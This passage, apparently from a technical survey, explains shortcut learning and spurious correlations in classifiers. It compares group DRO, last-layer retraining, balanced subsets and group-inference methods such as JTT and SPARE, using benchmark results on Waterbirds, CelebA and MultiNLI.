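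Subsampling does change the limit, because it removes conditions. In the earlier linear example, with 950 aligned and 50 conflicting training examples, fitting them all took a squared norm of 201 with the attribute alone and about 463 with the core feature alone. Reweighting changes neither number. Suppose instead that only 50 of the aligned examples are kept. The core-only model then has fewer noisy examples to memorise, and its squared norm falls to about 47. The attribute becomes useless, since any weight on it helps fit 50 examples and makes the other 50 harder to fit. Without the core feature, the smallest-norm solution memorises all 100 examples, at a squared norm of 100. The max-margin classifier will therefore rely on the core feature.

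This argument concerns the end point of training. Reweighting can still help when training stops early or when the model can't fit all its data, as it did for the small models.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) keeps all the data and changes the objective. ERM minimises the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

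minimise over θ: max over g in G of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; (xᵢ, yᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. The sizes of the groups no longer affect how much each one counts. As with worst-group accuracy, the guarantee extends to every mixture of the groups.

In the earlier Gaussian example, ERM favours the predictor that uses both features, while a method that minimised the worst group's error would choose the core-only predictor.

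Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm weights each group's loss, increases the weight while that loss is high, and updates the model using the weighted losses. They compared it with ERM under three training regimes: the usual settings, a much stronger penalty on squared weights, and early stopping, which ends training before the model fits all its data. The table gives accuracy on new examples.

| Dataset | Training regime | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Average, group DRO |
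|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | Usual | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | Usual | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

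Under the usual settings, the ERM networks had almost no training loss in any group, so they were already nearly optimal for both the ERM and group DRO objectives. This left little for group DRO to improve, and Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO doesn't help in this regime. That fits the results on CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO scored 17 points higher than ERM.

When a strong penalty or early stopping keeps a network from fitting all its training data, ERM loses accuracy mainly on the rare groups. Group DRO prevents most of that loss. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, networks trained with group DRO still classified 97.5% of the worst group's training images correctly and kept most of that accuracy on new images. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but the penalty did not.

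Group DRO therefore avoids much of the shortcut even though the data are as skewed as before. This agrees with the theory of how shortcuts arise when the core features are sufficient, in which biased sampling and the learning rule together produce the shortcut. But someone has to record the group of every training example, and the method protects only the recorded groups.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that in any division of the population, there is at least one group whose omission means that either the ERM model is already optimal for the remaining groups or some optimal group DRO model is worse than ERM on the omitted group. This doesn't imply that leaving out a group usually does harm. In their experiments on chest X-rays, they gave group DRO the patients' race but not their gender, and tested it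 on every combination of the two. Its worst-group accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 41.7% for ERM.

### Balancing only the last layer

A network's last layer turns its internal features into a prediction. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) trains a network by ERM on the skewed data, freezes everything except this layer, and retrains the layer on a smaller set with balanced groups. This can help only if the network has already learned to recognise the bird.

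In 2023 experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA, compared with 81.9% and 67.2% for ERM with balanced classes. The networks had therefore learned useful core features from the skewed data, and much of the failure came from how the last layer combined those features with the shortcut. This matches the chest X-ray result, where balancing changed how much the network relied on patient sex more than how much information about sex it contained.

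However, some of the gain doesn't depend on balancing the groups. LaBonte and colleagues also split a training set in two, trained on one part, and retrained the last layer on the other, balancing the classes but not the groups. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17% higher than with class-balanced ERM on the whole set, even though both parts had the same skew between groups. They call this result surprising and unexplained.

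Adding images can also balance a dataset. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) used an image generator to double the size of each dataset, producing more images of the rare groups. They then retrained the last layer on a separate set of generated images, evenly divided among the groups. Worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. Unlike subsampling, this method keeps every original image, but it depends on the generator to draw the rare groups correctly.

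### Less biased subsets that do no better

Developers often train on a selected subset of a large dataset to save computing time. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested whether a less biased subset gives a more robust model. They compared several ways of choosing examples from ten datasets and measured each subset's bias level, which is the strongest association in it between a label and an attribute value.

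The table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of each dataset. The "balanced" subsets contain randomly chosen examples from each group, in numbers as equal as the data allow. The "hardest" subsets contain the examples with the highest EL2N scores, which measure prediction error. In the three UrbanCars datasets, car type correlates with the background (B), a nearby object (C) or both (A).

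| Dataset | Random | Balanced | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0% | 84.4% | 87.2% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% |
| UrbanCars-A | 16.8% | 50.4% | 23.2% |
| UrbanCars-B | 44.8% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| UrbanCars-C | 52.0% | 61.6% | 54.0% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.0% |
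| NICO++ | 44.0% | 40.0% | 44.0% |

Choosing the hardest examples lowered the bias level on the five datasets that Dharmasiri and colleagues examined most closely, because conflicting examples tend to be hard. But on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 14 points lower with the hardest examples than with a random subset. In very small subsets, the hardest examples had the lowest bias levels but gave worse results than random examples.

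This is weak evidence against the idea that skewed sampling causes shortcuts, because picking hard examples changes both the proportions of the groups and which examples represent each group. Mislabelled pictures and oddities that a model learns little from often get high difficulty scores. Dharmasiri and colleagues confirmed that the choice of examples matters by fixing the number from each group on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C. At the same bias level, taking the hardest examples within each group gave worse results than taking random ones. In some very small subsets, dropping the hardest 3% of images before selection raised both the bias level and worst-group accuracy.

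Comparing random and balanced subsets is a fairer test because it keeps the total size fixed and draws at random within each group. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy by 5 to 34 points on seven of the ten datasets. Accuracy rose on Waterbirds even though the "balanced" subset there was still far from even. Only 240 images in the whole dataset have mismatched backgrounds, so at least 87% of the subset's 1,918 images had matching ones.

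MultiNLI, one of the three exceptions, has a similar limit. An equal division would need 13,745 pairs per group, but every group with negation words has fewer. If the subset included all the pairs with a negation word, 76% of them were still contradictions, the same as in the full dataset, so balancing made negation more common but no less reliable as a cue. The NICO++ scores are all even whole numbers, as they would be if the worst group had 50 test images. If so, the four-point drop is two images. CivilComments has no such simple explanation, although its ambiguous labels may play a part.

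Skewed group proportions are one cause of poor worst-group accuracy, and reducing the skew usually helps. But making the groups equal in size doesn't correct for unrepresentative or mislabelled examples within them.

### Current results on the benchmarks

Recent work has mostly tried to match group DRO without needing group annotations. Gourabathina and colleagues propose MARLA, which adds a small correction to a network trained by ERM, based on the examples where the network gives the correct label a low probability. The table compares MARLA's worst-group accuracy with that of older methods. The first three rows come from the MARLA paper and the last two from the comparison by LaBonte and colleagues.

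| Method | Use of group annotations | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% |
| MARLA | None | 90.1% | 82.8% | 69.7% |
| MARLA | Choosing settings | 90.7% | 85.0% | 69.6% |
| DFR | Retraining the last layer, choosing settings | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | All of training, choosing settings | 90.7% | 90.6% | 73.5% |

On Waterbirds, annotations no longer make much difference. On CelebA, group DRO is still about eight points ahead of MARLA without annotations, but that is only 14 photographs because the test set has 180 blond men. On MultiNLI, where average accuracy is only about 81%, no method does much better than ERM.

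### Pretraining on web-scale data

All these networks learned their task from a skewed training set. A model trained on billions of pictures and captions from the web may not need a training set for the task. *Vision-language models* such as CLIP learn to match images with text, and can classify a photograph *zero-shot*, without training on the task, by choosing the description that fits it best.

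In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 vision-language models on CelebA and on UrbanCars with both misleading cues. The best one reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars. The CelebA result is far above that of ERM networks trained on CelebA itself and close to that of group DRO. In the best case, avoiding the skewed training set therefore removed most of the failure, as expected if that skew was a main cause.

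Other models did much worse, and general ability did not reliably predict which ones. One model nearly matched the best one's accuracy on ImageNet (83.0% against 83.1%) but scored only 31.2% on the worst UrbanCars group. Across all the models, the rank correlation between the number of parameters and accuracy was 0.68 for ImageNet, 0.48 for the worst CelebA group and 0.05 for the worst UrbanCars group. For the amount of training data, the correlations were 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41, in the same order.

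Sarridis and colleagues also report that enlarging a model while holding other factors constant lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 4.2 points on average. Of the 26 overlapping comparisons behind this average, made within 11 sets of models, 12 showed a gain and 13 a loss. The average decline comes from a single line of models, SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2. The other 17 comparisons average a gain of about 1.5 points. The results support the claim that enlarging a model doesn't reliably help, but not the claim that it does harm.

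More data helped about equally when the background and object matched the car and when they contradicted it (correlations of 0.53 and 0.54). Larger datasets may therefore improve recognition in general without making models less dependent on these cues. Larger models improved mainly on the matching pictures (0.52, against 0.16 for the contradictory ones), which would be expected if they were better at using context.

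Web data are skewed too, since some things appear together far more often than others. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured this in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images. For each pair of words they calculated

log [P(c₁, c₂) / (P(c₁) P(c₂))],

which is the logarithm of the ratio B used earlier to define aligned and conflicting groups, with two words in place of a label and an attribute. They then generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an object to be recognised next to something else. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was 14 points more accurate on the 5% of pictures with the most strongly associated pairs than on the 5% with the least. Using a much larger model narrowed the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

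Generated pictures of unusual pairs might simply be stranger. To reduce that problem, Qu and Xie pasted small images of other objects onto real photographs, and still found a gap of 10 points between strongly and weakly associated pairs. Training on such edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point on new photographs edited the same way, but made little difference on the generated pictures. The weakness carried over to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images using CLIP's features. LLaVA tended to answer "yes" when a question mentioned things that often occur together, whatever the picture showed.

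Chatbots that accept images have made similar errors. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They looked for errors caused by a misleading cue, such as judging that it is raining because someone holds an umbrella, and kept 124 cases in which adding the cue to generated images lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more. All 15 models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. OpenAI's o3 scored 29.0% on these questions and 85.5% on ordinary ones from the same sources.

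The scores are low partly because the test included only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. On newly generated images with the same cues, o3 scored 50.0%. The 124 cases come from a pool of 55,911 questions, so they show that such errors exist but not that they are common. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't indicate how well current models would do.

Changing the training data also helped here. SpuriVerse fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images in which the cue pointed to the wrong answer. The model's accuracy on cues it had not been trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, though the test had only about 25 questions. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points, which suggests it had been using many of these cues to answer correctly.

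## Finding small groups when the attribute was not recorded

Most datasets record only the label, so a developer who wants to balance the groups has to find out which group each example belongs to. Annotating every example with the attribute is expensive, and *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that the annotators need a clear understanding of both the label and the attribute. Someone also has to suspect the right attribute first. A team that collects chest X-rays may never think to record which style of metal marker each one has.

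*Group inference* methods try to recover the groups from the inputs and labels. Most of them train a model by ERM and look for examples that it treats differently from the rest of their class. These methods need some assumption about what a shortcut looks like, because a feature's predictive power does not show whether it is a shortcut. In the earlier Gaussian example, the attribute predicted the label better than the noisy core feature did. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that inferring groups requires some prior knowledge of the spurious correlation.

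### Errors of a first model

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, uses the simplest signal, a network's errors on its training data. It trains a first network by ERM for a limited number of passes and collects the examples that the network gets wrong. It then trains a second network on the data with extra copies of those examples. The method assumes that the first network has learned the shortcut but has not yet fitted the exceptions.

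Garg and colleagues calculate how many of the errors would come from conflicting examples. Let the attribute match the label with probability p, and let the first network follow the attribute except in a share ε of cases. It then misclassifies a share ε of the aligned examples and 1 − ε of the conflicting ones, so the conflicting share of all errors is

(1 − ε)(1 − p) / [(1 − ε)(1 − p) + εp].

For p = 0.95, conflicting examples make up 72% of the errors at ε = 0.02, 50% at ε = 0.05 and 32% at ε = 0.1. Aligned examples are so common that even a low error rate among them produces many false alarms. A stronger correlation lowers the share of conflicting examples, to only a third at p = 0.99 and ε = 0.02.

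Training the first network for too long causes the opposite problem. The fully trained ERM networks of Sagawa and colleagues made almost no training errors, so JTT would have had almost no examples to collect. The developer has to choose when to stop. In their work on simplicity bias, Yang and colleagues report that earlier methods search from 1 to 60 passes.

When JTT's first network stops training can affect which shortcut the final network still relies on. When Yang and colleagues stopped the first network after one pass on UrbanCars, the final network lost 8 points of accuracy on pictures with a misleading background and 13 on pictures with a misleading object. After two passes, it lost 23 points with a misleading background and 5 with a misleading object. When both cues were misleading, it lost 40 points after one pass and 52 after two.

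Garg and colleagues build the split into the classifier. Their network is a tree that sends the examples it classifies correctly to an "easy" leaf for their class and the ones it misclassifies to a "hard" leaf. Each leaf has its own output. The hard leaves received 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men.

A leaf can contain most of a group and still consist mainly of other examples. The easy leaf for blond hair contained only 74% of blond women, who outnumber blond men by 16 to 1 in the training set. If the remaining women all went to the hard leaf, they would outnumber the men there by almost 6 to 1. The hard leaf for other hair colours contained only 29% of non-blond women, the larger of the two conflicting groups.

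### Clusters in early outputs

JTT considers only whether a prediction is right, which discards information about how confident the network was. SPARE, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, uses the outputs themselves. Early in training, the attribute pushes the outputs for aligned and conflicting examples in opposite directions. If the classes are equally common, the gap between the two groups within a class is proportional to

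(2p − 1) × (attribute strength)².

The core feature shifts both groups by the same amount, so it does not affect the gap between them. The groups can therefore form separate clusters even when the network classifies both correctly, if the gap is large compared with the noise.

SPARE clusters the network's outputs within each class, usually after one or two passes through the training data, and then samples more often from the smaller clusters. Clustering all the classes together would mostly recover the labels, since the network is learning to predict them. SPARE chooses the number of clusters by measuring how well separated they are.

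In Yang and colleagues' comparison, SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, compared with 83.1% and 81.5% for JTT. Some of this lead comes from how SPARE uses the groups, since accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 86.2% when they copied examples from SPARE's clusters the way JTT does. On UrbanCars, they report 76.9% for SPARE and 55.8% for JTT, but their breakdown by misleading cue implies 87.7% for SPARE.

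An older method, GEORGE, clusters a network's internal features at the end of training. It reached 76.2% on Waterbirds but only 54.9% on CelebA, about seven points above ERM. Its clusters on CelebA may have had little to do with gender.

Yang and colleagues also tried SPARE on a set of ImageNet photographs with no known spurious correlation. They inspected the clusters after 2, 4, 6 and 8 passes and noticed that one cluster of insects showed green leaves and that the network mistook many frogs for insects. They then labelled the backgrounds of both classes by hand to check the result. SPARE had found 92.8% of the minority examples, compared with 82.6% for JTT. Retraining raised accuracy on the rare frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%, but all the reported scores for this group are multiples of 1/26, so if the group had 26 test images, the gain was three more images classified correctly.

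### Distance from the class average

Li and colleagues look for small groups using distances in the network's feature space instead of its errors. If most waterbirds appear on water, the average of all waterbirds in that space is shifted towards the features of water backgrounds. A waterbird on land may then be closer to the landbird average than to the average of its own class.

Their mathematical model gives the exact condition for this. Each example is

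x = (Ba, y, noise),

where the label y and the attribute a are +1 or −1, B is the strength of the attribute relative to the core feature, and the noise averages zero. Since a equals y with probability p, its average within a class is (2p − 1)y. The class average is therefore

C(y) = ((2p − 1)By, y, 0).

The average of the other class is the same vector with the opposite sign. When we subtract the squared distance to the other average from the squared distance to the example's own, everything cancels except −4 times the product of x and C(y):

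|x − C(y)|² − |x − C(−y)|² = −4[(2p − 1)B² × ay + 1].

For an aligned example, ay = 1 and the difference is negative, so the example is closer to its own average. For a conflicting example, ay = −1 and the difference is 4[(2p − 1)B² − 1]. The example is closer to the wrong average exactly when

(2p − 1)B² > 1.

This requires B² above 1.11 (B above 1.05) at p = 0.95, and B² above 5 (B above 2.24) at p = 0.6. If B is 1.5 and p = 0.95, the difference is −12.1 for aligned examples and +4.1 for conflicting ones, so its sign separates them perfectly. With the same B and p = 0.6, the values are −5.8 and −2.2, so every example is closer to its own average and the rule finds no minority.

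The groups still have different values in the second case, so an ideal clustering method could separate them, but noise in real features blurs such gaps. If the core feature had a standard deviation of 1, as in the Gaussian example, then at p = 0.6 and B = 2 the rule would flag 42% of conflicting examples and 4% of aligned ones, even though (2p − 1)B² is only 0.8.

Under the same condition, the attribute's contribution to a network's output grows faster early in training than the core feature's. The rule therefore works best on the shortcuts that a network learns first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail for weaker ones.

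After splitting each class, they average the centres of its two parts with equal weight. In the model, this gives (0, y, 0), the class average in a population where the attribute is unrelated to the label. They then rescale the features to bring each example closer to this point, which shrinks the attribute without changing the core feature. Finally, they retrain the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 84.3% on CelebA. When they replaced the inferred groups on Waterbirds with random ones, worst-group accuracy was only 74.0%, so the split contained information about the background.

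### Sensitivity to blurring after training

The methods above mostly rely on a network that has not yet memorised the exceptions. Kumar's blurring test instead uses a fully trained network and flags the images whose predicted label changes after blurring. It needs only two predictions per image and does not require choosing when to stop training.

On Waterbirds, the method flagged 462 training images. Of these, 169 had mismatched backgrounds, which is 70.4% of all such images but 36.6% of those flagged. Kumar retrained the network while sampling equally from four sets, the flagged and unflagged images of each type of bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Sampling equally from the true groups gave 85.8%.

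The false alarms dilute the flagged sets, although Kumar argues that they do little harm because they only give some ordinary images extra weight. With the reported counts, mismatched backgrounds rise from 5% of each bird type to 18% of the sampled landbirds and 26% of the sampled waterbirds. The odds ratio between bird and background falls from about 360 to 13, whereas sampling from the true groups would bring it to 1. Without the false alarms, mismatched backgrounds would make up about 51% of the sample for each bird type, even with 30% of the mismatched images still undetected.

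Kumar tried only one amount of blur, in a single run on Waterbirds. Blurring would not remove hair colour, the core feature in CelebA, so that dataset might need a different perturbation.

### Whether the inferred groups are the intended ones

An improvement in worst-group accuracy does not prove that a method found the intended attribute. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts inside a trained network without using attribute labels. They break its features into "concepts", which are directions that are strongly active in similar patches of different images. For each misclassified image, they compute how a small change to the features would correct the prediction. They treat a concept as a likely shortcut if these corrections tend to add it to images of a class that the network missed and remove it from images that the network wrongly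 assigned to that class.

On Waterbirds, these concepts matched the background fairly well. On CelebA, their average correlation with gender was only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the other concepts, and none exceeded 0.4. The patches suggested that one of the main directions captured hair shape and length. Even so, suppressing the concepts raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 43.4% to 53.8%. Suppressing random concepts gave 45.4%, but with an uncertainty of 17.9 points, so the comparison does not show that the choice of concepts mattered.

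Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, checked inferred groups against the true ones. They tested Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to each prediction and clusters similar heatmaps. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images, and minority groups had as few as 10.

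SpRAy recovered the groups almost perfectly when the attribute was the brightness of a plain background. It did much worse on photographs of smiling and unsmiling people, where the attribute was how opaque a watermark was. It put 30 photographs of unsmiling people in the group with a bold watermark, but only six of them (20%) belonged there, and it missed another four that did. That 20% is far above the 2% expected by chance, but a method that balanced these groups would mostly give extra weight to the wrong photographs.

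Delzer and Bender obtained no usable groups for blond hair and gender. The clusters often followed the colour of the background instead, perhaps because it correlated with hair colour in such a small sample. In tissue images from two hospitals, SpRAy detected a black bar that covered part of some images, rather than the difference in staining. These clusters may reflect real shortcuts, but they would not help a developer who wanted to protect blond men.

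Even the successful cases took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps and outlined the clusters by eye. They doubt that someone who did not already know the attribute could have found the same clusters.

### Two criteria for useful groups

A correct split into majority and minority can still be too coarse. *Invariant learning* looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every group, and a method called EIIL supplies these groups by separating examples that fit a first model's shortcut from those that do not. Chen and colleagues show that such a split can fail two necessary criteria.

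One condition is called *falsity exposure*. If a spurious feature predicts the label in the data as a whole, its relation to the label must differ between the groups. Otherwise, invariant learning has no basis for rejecting the feature.

Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of photographs and a colour tint matches it in 80%, and that the two are independent among birds of the same type. A first model that uses both will always follow the background when they disagree, because the background is the stronger cue. The split therefore separates birds with matching backgrounds from birds with mismatched ones. The tint matches the bird 80% of the time in both groups, so it looks like a reliable feature, and the final model will use it.

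The other criterion is *label balance*, which requires the labels to have the same proportions in every group. When Chen and colleagues applied EIIL to MultiNLI, one group had 2.87 examples of the first label for each example of the second, and the other had 0.17, so the split had separated the examples partly by label. If a core feature makes the first label four times as likely as the second when the labels are equally common, the odds of the first label given that feature would be 4 × 2.87 = 11.5 in one group, a probability of 92%, and 4 × 0.17 = 0.68 in the other, a probability of 40%. A model that used only this feature would therefore fail the test of invariance.

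Chen and colleagues propose a different grouping that meets both criteria if the first model captures the spurious features perfectly. They group examples by the first model's prediction, so that the prediction gives no further information about the label within each group, and then weight the examples so that the labels have equal weight.

Their proofs concern invariant learning, but the problem with the tint also affects reweighting and subsampling. Balancing the backgrounds would leave the tint matching the bird 80% of the time. UrbanCars has two such cues, which may be why JTT often reduced the effect of one but not the other. Label balance matters less for methods like SPARE and Kumar's, which split each class separately.

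### Noisy annotations

Recorded attributes can also be wrong. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) cite measured error rates as high as 40% in human image labels and suspect that attribute annotations are similarly unreliable. They analyse the effect of randomly flipping a fixed share of the annotations of a two-valued attribute.

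Small annotation error rates matter because the majority is so large. If 95% of examples are aligned and 5% of the annotations are wrong, then 4.75% of all examples are conflicting and correctly annotated, and another 4.75% are aligned but annotated as conflicting. Half of the apparent minority therefore belongs in the majority. The same formula applies to the errors of a first model, which in effect annotates the attribute with an error rate of ε.

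The table uses Stromberg and colleagues' formulas, assuming a match rate of 95% and equally common labels. The last column gives the share of conflicting examples after subsampling to make the apparent groups equal in size.

| Wrong annotations | Apparent minority that truly conflicts | Conflicting share after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 84% | 42% |
| 5% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 32% | 16% |
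| 20% | 17% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |

When 5% of annotations are wrong, balancing leaves a match rate of 75%. In the Gaussian example, the best predictor for such data misclassifies 33% of conflicting examples. This is about half the 68% error with no balancing, but about twice the 16% error with perfect balancing.

Stromberg and colleagues prove that, for a linear last layer with unlimited data, subsampling and reweighting give the same worst-group accuracy, and that this accuracy falls to the level of ERM as the error rate in the annotations approaches 50%. The proof assumes symmetric groups with the same spread. Annotation errors don't affect ERM, because it never uses the annotations.

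One proposed method ignores the annotations and infers which examples belong to the minority. It trains a linear classifier on a network's features, with a penalty strong enough that the classifier keeps only a few of them. The method assumes that these few are the spurious ones, so it treats the examples the classifier gets wrong as the minority and gives them more weight. On several datasets, it did better than methods that relied on annotations with 5% noise.

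### Group labels in the validation set

Many methods that train without group annotations still use them to choose settings. JTT's developers chose how long to train the first network and how many copies of its errors to add by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set with recorded attributes. Nam and colleagues stress how sensitive the results are to such choices. In experiments by Puli and colleagues, using group annotations only to choose settings raised even ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.5% to 72.8%.

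The table shows where each method uses attribute labels. The scores for JTT, GEORGE and SPARE come from Yang and colleagues, and the other scores come from the papers that proposed the methods, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Method | Signal | Attribute labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Errors of a first model | Choosing settings for both stages | 83.1% | 81.5% |
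| GEORGE | Clusters in final features | None | 76.2% | 54.9% |
| SPARE | Clusters in early outputs | Choosing when to cluster | 91.6% | 90.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Distance from class average | None | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| Garg and colleagues | Errors at each split of a tree | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Kumar | Sensitivity to blurring | None | 80.8% | not tested |

Published comparisons disagree about whether JTT uses attribute labels in validation. Li and colleagues list it as not using them, while Yang and colleagues and Garg and colleagues list it as using them. For SPARE, Yang and colleagues chose when to cluster by how well the clusters matched the recorded groups. They argue that the recorded groups are not essential for this choice, because their theory narrows it to the first few passes through the training data, and their ImageNet test relied on visual inspection instead.

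A validation set can help even without attribute labels. Li and colleagues learned their rescaling of the features from validation images. In Waterbirds, these 1,199 images have balanced backgrounds, so about 600 are mismatched, compared with 240 in the whole training set. A balanced set also has p = 0.5, so its class averages cannot meet the condition (2p − 1)B² > 1. The theorem therefore doesn't fully explain the method's success on Waterbirds, and a developer whose validation data were as skewed as the training data might see a smaller gain.

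Delzer and Bender tested that situation, mostly on datasets with only two validation images in each minority group, so a group's validation accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On the smiling photographs, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true groups and 40.8% with SpRAy's inaccurate ones. Accurate groups should not give a much worse result, and Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to unreliable model selection.

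Garg and colleagues choose settings using inferred groups, so they don't need attribute labels. They divide the validation images among the leaves of their tree and use the lowest accuracy in any leaf as a substitute for worst-group accuracy. This substitute tracked true worst-group accuracy closely on their benchmarks, but they warn that it can fall too early and stop the tree from growing. It also depends on the same split it is used to evaluate, so it might not reveal a shortcut that the tree had failed to separate.

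If some attribute labels are available, a developer can also use them for training. Nam and colleagues use a few annotated examples and many unannotated ones to train a second model to predict the attribute, then run group DRO on the predicted groups. Predictions tend to favour the common groups, so the method sets a separate confidence threshold for each group so that each contributes the same number of examples to the attribute model's training.

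On CelebA, 993 annotated photographs were enough to match group DRO trained with full annotations. That is a twentieth of the validation set that methods like JTT use to choose settings. At CelebA's usual proportions, only eight or nine of these photographs would show blond men, but the attribute model can learn to recognise gender from all 993.
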